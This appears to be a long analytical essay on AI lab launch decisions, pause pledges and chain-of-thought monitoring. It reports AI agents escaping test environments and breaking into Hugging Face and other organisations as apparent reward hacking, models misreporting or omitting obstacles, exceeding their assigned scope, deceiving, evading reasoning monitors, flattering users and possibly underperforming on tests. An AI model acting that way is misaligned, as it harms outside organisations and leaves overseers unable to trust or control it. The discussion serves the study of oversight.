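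Anthropic's decision not to release Claude first may have been the most expensive one in this section. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and made OpenAI a household name, and Claude followed three and a half months later. Nobody knows how much of that fame Anthropic would have won by going first, since it was a small company and would have needed a product and enough chips to serve it.

This case is weak evidence about safety reviewers, though. The company's leaders acted because they worried about starting a race, and Anthropic didn't claim that its testers had found something dangerous in Claude. The benefit that executives saw in caution (B in the earlier formula) was probably large enough without persuasion from staff. The account also comes only from Anthropic, and it helps the company's reputation.

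### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, its first major model after adopting the Preparedness Framework, on 13 May 2024. In July the *Washington Post* reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that safety staff had felt pressed to hurry through the new tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited employees to a launch party before it knew the results. An unnamed member of the preparedness team confirmed to the newspaper that the company had squeezed the testing into a single week. This person thought that was enough time to complete the tests but not a good way to do them. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for employees.

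The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2024 that safety staff had worked 20-hour days on GPT-4o without time to check their work, and that a later analysis had found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion. That finding is hard to reconcile with the system card OpenAI published in August, which rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion, a level at which the company's framework then allowed release. Either the *Journal*'s sources were describing a different internal standard, or the two analyses disagreed.

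In these reports, OpenAI staff wanted more time before the GPT-4o launch, perhaps a few weeks, but nobody asked the company to cancel the model. A delay would have prevented OpenAI from launching a day before Google's annual developer conference. Rohin Shah describes a similar limit on his team at Google DeepMind, which can ask for more time only up to a point. The evidence about OpenAI comes from leaks, but a member of the responsible team and the company's spokesperson both confirmed part of it, so the haste is fairly certain. It is much less clear whether the haste let anything harmful through.

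### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI gave its most candid account of a launch decision after a much smaller release, an update to GPT-4o that it rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began to restore the previous version the next day.

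In May, OpenAI published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The company had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard automated tests and offered the update to a small share of users, and both results looked good. Some of the experienced testers who talked to the model said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh a few testers' unease against favourable numbers. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

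OpenAI could easily have followed the testers' advice by keeping the old model running while it looked into their complaint. If the adoption of safeguards depended on how little they burdened the company, the testers would have prevailed. They lost because they had only a hunch, while the other side had measurements. They also hadn't identified the fault. According to the post-mortem, some of them were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery, so an executive who wanted to act on their advice would have had trouble knowing what to fix.

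OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was a rough measure or the testers' judgement. This was a real concession to the reviewers, but OpenAI made it only after a public embarrassment.

Three months later, OpenAI delayed a different product, a model whose weights anyone would be able to download, before anything had gone wrong. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reports that Sam Altman postponed the release for a second time, about a week before the planned date, to allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. A company can't recall weights once people have copied them, whereas it can withdraw a flawed ChatGPT update in a day or two.

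OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattacks, as a malicious user might. They concluded that even this version fell short of the High threshold. OpenAI released the model for free on 5 August, after a delay of about three weeks. Altman did not say in his announcement who had asked for the extra tests.

### Selling a weaker version

In 2026 AI developers began to withhold particular abilities from most customers. That spring, Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected companies, including Apple, and gave up sales to everyone else, at least for a time. The reason was that a model able to find security flaws may also be able to exploit them (MacRumors, 2026). The press accounts cover the company's reasoning but not whether safety staff had to argue for the restriction.

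On 7 August, OpenAI said that after internal tests it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would expand its safety testing and pause any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this was possibly the first time a frontier developer had publicly slowed a model's release because of its hacking ability.

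On 1 September OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating. It would be the first model with that rating the company released, according to Fortune (2026), and was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers and planned to extend them later to more people doing defensive work through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. The Next Web (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations received the general version on 3 September and that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days.

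Before the launch, OpenAI had also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before employees start using it, according to its safety overview for Astra. In the four steps of adoption, that makes testing a condition of the work. OpenAI's published results for Astra were mostly encouraging. The company found Astra significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. When it simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many serious misalignment warnings as Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI ran these tests on its own model, but they give an idea of the level Astra's successor had to match.

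The launch came four weeks after the slowdown was announced, but the delay may have been longer or shorter, depending on the launch date OpenAI had in mind before August. The company also used more computing power for monitoring and gave up some cybersecurity customers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic had just insisted its own precautions were good enough and it didn't need to slow down. So OpenAI risked falling behind its main rival while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

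The restriction itself cost OpenAI less than it seems, because competitors had similar ones, so a customer OpenAI turns away can't simply buy the same thing from a rival. Futurum says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep their most capable cybersecurity models for vetted customers, and that they reached this decision independently. They probably didn't, since Anthropic's restriction was public months before OpenAI's and each company watches the others. OpenAI may also recover some of the lost revenue by selling cybersecurity capabilities separately. In November it announced GPT-6 Cyber, which its *Safety* page lists as a product.

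The testers' findings evidently influenced the terms on which OpenAI released Astra. There is no public sign that anyone on the safety staff wanted the company to withhold the model entirely, so the case doesn't show what would have happened if someone had.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to put its newest AI model into ChatGPT and Codex in October. On 28 September, a day before the company's annual developer conference, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped the plan, and the company confirmed this the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

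OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking back, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done. Jain told the *Journal* that it had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not name, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

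GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in one respect by becoming less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The improvement and the faults may be connected. A model rewarded in training for persisting may learn to use methods that nobody approved and leave them out of its report. Jain said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off, which fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

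GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest case on record of safety reviewers getting their way. NDTV Profit describes researchers flagging the model's behaviour during testing, and OpenAI then gave up the flagship launch. The problem was one of alignment, and nobody reported that the model had crossed a new danger threshold, so OpenAI's framework probably didn't compel the decision. The company's May 2025 promise to let deception block a launch could have, though nobody at OpenAI seems to have publicly linked the decision to that promise.

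Some circumstances make the decision less impressive. OpenAI announced it eight days after one of its models escaped from a training environment, and while it had suspended training of its most capable models. That week, few executives would have wanted to defend a model that exceeded its instructions, and customers who run agents on their own files don't want such a model either. The rest of the 6.1 generation went ahead, so the company's loss was limited to the top of its range. OpenAI sold a lighter model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for another, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October. The public still doesn't know who made the decision, or whether the executives needed persuading.

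### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, 50 days after confirming that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the Critical threshold in cyberattack and the High threshold in biology and chemistry. It was also the first model OpenAI had released that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI systems.

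OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is an obstacle to completing a task. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) explains that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they had run into when they reported on their work. They also resisted jailbreaks less well in early tests. GPT-6.2 Astra more often showed signs of recognising a test, and the blogger thezvi, quoting the card, adds that it was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

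OpenAI at least partly fixed the weakness to jailbreaks by adjusting what the models refuse. It announced an investigation into the causes of the omissions, but released the models anyway.

OpenAI was stricter about hacking. It tested whether its models could exploit recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine to run code of their choosing. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The security firm Irregular found that GPT-6.2 Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, but that no model solved its 15 hardest challenges, and thezvi reads its results as showing no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI nevertheless tightened the default limits so far that, it acknowledges, the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for cybersecurity work that it permits. The company clearly gave up some usefulness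 to legitimate customers for the sake of safety, in a field where its own tests showed the model improving.

The self-improvement rating mattered inside the company as well, because a model that can help build its successors could corrupt the research it works on. OpenAI checked GPT-6.2 Astra's behaviour and isolated its research environments more thoroughly before expanding staff use of the model. Thezvi credited OpenAI with admitting the rating, and thought the precautions had some value but wouldn't be enough in the highest-stakes situations.

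The biology review is the best documented, because SecureBio, the outside tester, published its dates in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio evaluates how AI models could help someone misuse biology. It received early access on 26 October and sent OpenAI its first findings on 30 October. One of its tests asks an agent to help get round the screening that DNA-synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders. With OpenAI's separate biology classifiers turned off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1%. OpenAI supplied new versions on 6 November, and the model then refused every request with the classifiers still off. SecureBio delivered its final report a week later, four days before the launch.

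The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault would probably not have reached ordinary customers. SecureBio argues that the model's own refusals still matter, because attackers may bypass classifiers and OpenAI can turn them off for trusted users. An outside reviewer found a specific, measurable fault, and the company fixed it within a week, with no reported delay to the launch. Almost everyone in the debate about insiders would expect a developer to grant such a request.

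### Did the standard change?

In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work. In November, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, which reported its work less fully than GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. The two decisions can be consistent. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra had problems with staying within scope and with reporting. GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have recovered on scope, because OpenAI found that both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those that measure agentic work. Its reporting was still worse than GPT-6 Astra's, but may have been much better than GPT-6.1 Astra's. Leaving an obstacle out of a report may also be less serious than whatever GPT-6.1 Astra did when it misreported its actions.

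OpenAI's bar for launching a model was probably always an overall judgement, in which gains in one area can offset losses in another. GPT-6.2 Astra was worse than its predecessor in at least one important respect, so if OpenAI ever had a rule against that, it must have dropped it. An overall judgement is sensible, since nearly every new model is worse at something, but it is easier to bend than a fixed number because the people making it can give a fault less weight when they badly want to launch.

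OpenAI had reasons to want the launch to go ahead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A second cancellation in a row would probably have cost much more than the first. OpenAI had also strengthened its precautions since the first cancellation, with wider monitoring, offline training and Control Room. A company that can catch a model's misconduct more reliably can reasonably tolerate a little more of it. But most of these measures protect OpenAI's own systems and do little for a customer who receives an incomplete report from the model.

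On 29 October, OpenAI also updated its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The update doesn't settle the question, because a launch standard is about how often a model may depart from such a description.

The simplest way to find out whether OpenAI lowered its standard would be for it to publish the scores of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the two evaluations that Jain mentioned. OpenAI publishes system cards with the models it releases, so the scores of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it cancelled, are missing. Without them, the evidence is about as consistent with GPT-6.2 Astra passing an unchanged standard as with OpenAI lowering the standard.

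Even a full set of scores would be less informative than it used to be. Thezvi argues that tests become more misleading over time, so a model that only matches its predecessor's score may be less well aligned. He suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra detected some of the biology tests and underperformed on them, though this is a guess, and SecureBio described its own results simply as mixed. The general problem affects any recent launch review, because reviewers will have less to object to if a model behaves better when it detects signs that it is being watched.

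### Counting the decisions

The table lists the cases roughly by how much caution would have cost the company, from most to least. The order is a judgement, because the companies haven't put figures on these decisions. GPT-6.2 Astra appears twice because its reviewers found one problem that was cheap to address and one that was expensive.

| Launch | Cost of caution | What the company did | Did caution win? | Main source |
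|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2022 | A possible head start on ChatGPT | Held it back until March 2023 | Yes | Company |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | A flagship launch | Cancelled it | Yes | Leak, then company |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026: incomplete reports | Another flagship launch | Released it and began an investigation | No | Company |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Sales to most customers | Limited it to selected companies | Yes | Press |
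| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Weeks of delay, some cybersecurity sales, computing power | Released it late, with restrictions | Yes | Company |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | A fixed launch date | Kept the date, with a week of tests | No | Leak, partly confirmed |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | About three weeks | Delayed it | Yes | Chief executive |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | One routine update | Released it, then withdrew it | No | Company |
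| GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026: weak refusals | About a week's work | Fixed them before launch | Yes | Outside tester |

If the first seven rows count as costly, companies chose caution in five of the seven cases (71%), probably more than critics of working inside the companies would have predicted. But the share depends heavily on which cases are included. Anthropic in 2022 and OpenAI in July 2025 chose to wait without announcing that testers had found anything wrong, and the accounts of Claude Mythos Preview don't cover the internal review. Without those three, companies chose caution in two of four cases. Perhaps nobody on the safety staff objected to releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, in which case it wasn't a defeat for them. Excluding only that row raises the share to five out of six.

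Seven cases are too few to show much, even if it were clear how to count them. If they were a random sample of costly launch decisions, the true share of cautious ones could plausibly lie anywhere between 29% and 96% (the usual 95% interval), and they aren't a random sample. OpenAI made two of the five cautious decisions within two months of each other, after the same break-in, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Companies also like to announce their sacrifices. If executives had quietly refused just three other costly requests, and nobody had leaked them, the share would fall to five out of ten.

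The timing of these decisions is a little more informative. Anthropic held back Claude and later restricted Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI delayed its open-weight model, all without a public failure of their own prompting them. If the leaders already wanted to be cautious, as Anthropic's probably did, these decisions are consistent with the view that insiders win only safeguards that require little sacrifice. OpenAI's April 2025 update is harder to reconcile with that view, because the testers lost an argument that the company could have conceded with almost no sacrifice.

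OpenAI could settle much of this, without revealing anything dangerous, by publishing a yearly list of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and leadership's decision on each. The list would include refusals that never leaked and objections that nobody had to make public.

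## Pledges to pause, and the pauses of 2026

A developer that cancels a launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, can keep training its next model. If it stops training, its rivals may pull ahead, so executives have a strong reason to delay stopping while the evidence of danger is arguable. One remedy is to promise in advance to stop. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026. From July, OpenAI and Anthropic halted several kinds of training and testing anyway.

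### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was based on if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to move up to a stricter AI Safety Level. Anthropic described levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above largely undefined, because the models that would need them were several generations away.

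The promise to pause followed from these rules. In the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran Anthropic's ability to follow its safety procedures. The pause had no maximum length and applied whether or not competitors stopped too.

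Anthropic ended this with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The most demanding measures are among the recommendations, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, Anthropic recommends that any developer make a strong argument that even attackers backed by the most capable states couldn't cause a catastrophe by using or stealing it. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, better testing, and records of all critical development work, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble.

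Under an appendix, Anthropic must still delay in two situations. If it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

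The appendix doesn't cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless, so Anthropic would have no duty to delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have the clear lead that would oblige it to stop. In April the company added a sentence confirming that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which any company can do without a policy.

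### Reasons and replies

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation hadn't arisen yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends. A company that stops on evidence like this will struggle to persuade others to stop too.

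Another problem was that no company can build some safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Under the old promise, a company whose model called for such security might have had to stop for years. Anthropic considered defining levels 4 and 5 so that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat the policy's purpose. It also blamed the political climate. In a statement to Business Insider, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

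In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no developer's safety commitments are worth anything. Others expected Anthropic to keep making some effort, but nothing that would interfere much with its business. The critics also asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep.

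That question is hard for Anthropic to answer, because it counts the similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the first policy's successes. If rivals copied the promise, or something like it, they may also copy its removal. The collective action argument is a good reason to prefer a pledge that binds everyone, and the appendix is a partial step towards one. But the argument assumes that rivals' behaviour is fixed, and Anthropic's own record suggests that its example can change it.

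The timing also fits the view that insiders win only cheap safeguards. Anthropic reported that it had met level 3 "at reasonable costs" and warned that this might not hold for higher levels. It dropped the promise before keeping it became expensive. The public record doesn't show how most of the safety staff felt about this. Under the new policy, changes are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying it out. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

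### OpenAI's competitor clause

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* interpreted this as a sign of growing competitive pressure. The clause doesn't mention pausing, but it reflects the same reasoning as Anthropic's revision, that a company shouldn't have to accept all the disadvantages of caution when its rivals accept none.

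The conditions limit the damage more than the headlines suggested. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a reckless rival at 3. OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, so it could drop to 4 but not to 3. If the rival had the same clause, it couldn't use it to go lower, because OpenAI would still be more protective. Two companies that followed the rule would therefore not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. But one company without such a rule could lead all the others to lower theirs almost to its level.

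The 2025 forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made the more basic criticism that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", noting that its sections on safeguards generally don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. If that is right, the clause matters less than it seems, since a company that decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough rarely needs an exemption.

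The clause probably still stands. In May 2026 OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. On 18 August it announced that it would rewrite the framework, but it applied the existing thresholds to Astra two weeks later and to GPT-6.2 Astra in November. No rewritten version seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI has promised to announce any use of the clause, and there is no public sign that it has used it.

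The same framework requires adequate safeguards for a Critical model even during development, which is the closest OpenAI comes to a pledge to pause. In practice, this means slowing or stopping work until the safeguards exist.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models by running many agents in a controlled environment. The agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI didn't name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test scored them, which would make the break-in an extreme case of reward hacking.

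On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the test, so it took another four days to work out that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. The company has since reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

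### What stopped, and for how long

The two companies halted very different kinds of work in 2026, and the word "pause" hides a lot of the variation.

| Work halted | When | What came just before |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: employees' use of a model built for long tasks | Before the break-in became public | Staff noticed new kinds of failure |
| OpenAI: frontier models that could run code or reach the internet from research clusters | From July, resuming case by case | The break-in |
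| OpenAI: RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | The break-in, and signs that Astra might be Critical |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic: external cybersecurity tests and its riskier RL environments | July and August, for several weeks | Its models had breached real organisations |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A model in training reached the internet |
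| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | November to January, at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and that it was still holding back its largest planned training run. Smaller runs continued, partly to gather evidence that the large one would be safe. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. These were separate warnings, since Astra hadn't taken part in the break-in, and OpenAI's account doesn't show which mattered more.

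A configuration error made the September escape possible, and the escape led to an 11-day halt, which The Insider noted was OpenAI's second such pause in three months. A model affected by both halts would have lost 25 of the 73 days of training between 20 July and 1 October, or about a third.

The September halt seems to have been useful. While training was suspended, agents that OpenAI uses to attack its own research systems found ways onto the live internet through misconfigured services and previously unknown software flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. If OpenAI had resumed the next morning, it would have been training with those routes open. OpenAI also said it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. These findings all come from OpenAI's account of its own tests.

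Anthropic's summer halts followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April. It halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks, as it described at the end of August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

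### Stopping without a promise

In February, Anthropic argued that it couldn't promise to stop alone. By autumn, both Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped some of their most valuable work without an agreement that the other would do the same. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reported in December that OpenAI says its halt hurt it competitively, and that it stopped without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Anthropic had given this same situation as its reason for dropping its pledge.

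Part of OpenAI's slowdown followed from a written pledge. Its framework required it to slow work on Astra in August until the right safeguards were in place, Axios reported. OpenAI had no comparable written duty to halt its other models, and Anthropic had no duty to halt anything.

The halts were also much smaller than the one Anthropic had promised. Halts of two weeks, 11 days and six weeks are expensive, but each company could list what it needed to fix and expect to finish. Anthropic's original pledge could have required it to stop until it had defences that no private company can build. A company may willingly accept a delay of a few weeks and still refuse an open-ended one, so the events of 2026 don't show that Anthropic would have honoured that pledge at its higher levels. Amodei's own comparison gives a sense of how much delay a company can bear. If a developer leads by three months,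 a six-week delay uses up half of its lead.

### Incidents

The discovery of incidents explains the timing of most of the halts. OpenAI restricted its research clusters immediately after it learned of the break-in, and it stopped training in September after a model escaped again. Anthropic's breaches went back to April, but the company halted the work only once it knew about them, in the same month that OpenAI's agents made the news. Companies that don't monitor their models closely may discover such incidents late or never.

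The model built for long tasks fits less neatly. OpenAI suspended access to it after staff noticed failures, before the Hugging Face attack became public and without any outside victim or press coverage. This is the best evidence from OpenAI that insiders can get something stopped in a quiet period. But the company suspended the use of only one model and didn't stop training, and it acted after failures had already happened internally.

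### Warnings before July

If safety staff had warned about this kind of event and executives ignored them, the summer's halts would count as a case where insiders failed to persuade the company and an accident later did. General warnings are easy to find. The forum post that criticised OpenAI's 2025 framework praised it for prominently including the risks of misaligned models in use inside the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging its work, and admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached a dangerous level of research ability.

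Two weeks later, Anthropic's new version of its policy included a plan to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for concerning behaviour by people or models. The plan would have covered the tests in which its models were reaching real systems from April. But in August Anthropic was still examining only a small random sample of some of this traffic. Somebody at the company had evidently seen the need five months before the disclosure, but the company made the plan a goal without making it a condition of running the tests. Anthropic calls the goals in its safety roadmap "not hard commitments".

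Specific warnings are much harder to find. OpenAI's August account doesn't mention anyone asking for the July evaluation to be monitored, though a company has little reason to publish that. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times dates the review only to earlier in 2026, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI had the findings before the break-in. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains. Even if the newspaper is right, a reorganisation in July can't explain a gap in monitoring that already existed.

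Insiders' preparation probably affected how the pauses went more than whether they happened, since OpenAI could use its pauses to extend monitors it already had. But preparation may also make executives more willing to pause, because they can see how the pause will end.

### Fear of regulation

Companies might also have stopped to head off new laws. Axios noted that OpenAI and other developers were facing increased scrutiny when OpenAI announced its August measures. But both companies asked for regulation that autumn, which they would hardly have done if preventing it were their main motive. They may have wanted rules that would also bind their competitors, but that is a different motive from fear of being regulated.

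The AI laws already in force don't explain the halts either. In May OpenAI distinguished between its duties under the California and EU rules and internal practices that go further. Neither law required it to stop training. Executives may have worried more about ordinary criminal and civil law. Breaking into another company's computers is usually a crime when a person does it, and each organisation that OpenAI notified could have complained to the police or sued. Nobody has published evidence of what the lawyers advised, so this is a guess.

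An explanation based on regulation fits the February decision better. Anthropic blamed its retreat partly on governments putting competitiveness ahead of safety. In the earlier formula, outside pressure (P) was low when Anthropic withdrew its promise and rose sharply when agents began breaking into other companies' systems.

### Anthropic's six weeks

The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November is the hardest to explain by any outside event. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that the company had raised its own standard for alignment and security, and that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents" or any credible concern that one had occurred. Neither the law nor Anthropic's policy required the delay, and since April the policy had expressly left such decisions to the company.

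Anthropic also reassigned people who would otherwise have made its next model more capable. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to alignment, security and monitoring, and that the further group of more than 100 included some of its senior technical leaders. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that such moves make the decision a much greater sacrifice than a simple delay. The company has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which suggests that it had plenty of work for the extra weeks.

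There are reasons to be cautious about crediting safety staff with the delay. Amodei denied only that incidents directly caused it, and his own company and its main rival had just lost control of their models. It would be surprising if that had not affected the standard he considered adequate. He announced the delay in the same essay in which he asked for legislation on the pace of AI development, and a chief executive who wants other companies to slow down is more persuasive if his own already has. His company's founders were also worried about AI risk from the start, so the decision may show what its leaders believed (B in the formula) more than what its safety staff could get from reluctant executives.

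Still, this decision comes closer than any of the other halts to what supporters of working inside the companies would predict, which is that a company will take an expensive precaution without a recent accident of its own forcing it to. The decision will be easier to judge in January. Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks, so Anthropic could extend it if the security and alignment work falls short. An extension would be much stronger evidence for the supporters' view than the original delay, because the company would be giving up time it hadn't planned to lose.

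## The dispute over keeping models' reasoning readable

Keeping a model's reasoning readable may require a larger sacrifice than delaying training. After a delay, a developer can still train the model it had planned, but to keep reasoning readable it might have to turn down a more capable design, at least until someone invents another way to see what the model is doing. Safety researchers at several companies have asked developers to protect this readability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, agrees with them about the danger of losing it. No developer seems to have publicly promised to give up a more capable design for it.

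### What a monitor learns from the reasoning

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought can sometimes see a plan before the model carries it out. Actions alone are harder to interpret. For example, a command that copies a password file could be part of a repair or a break-in, and the model's reasoning may show which. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring the reasoning can work far better than monitoring only actions and outputs, and that longer reasoning is easier to monitor.

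Readable reasoning also helps researchers judge their own tests. In a November study, OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions OpenAI examined. If the models had suspected a test without writing it down, a good score would have looked more reassuring than it should.

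A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, did so 39% of the time. The reasoning can also mislead a model that is checking for violations. Britain's AI Security Institute asked GPT-6.2 Astra to check records of simulated work in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning.

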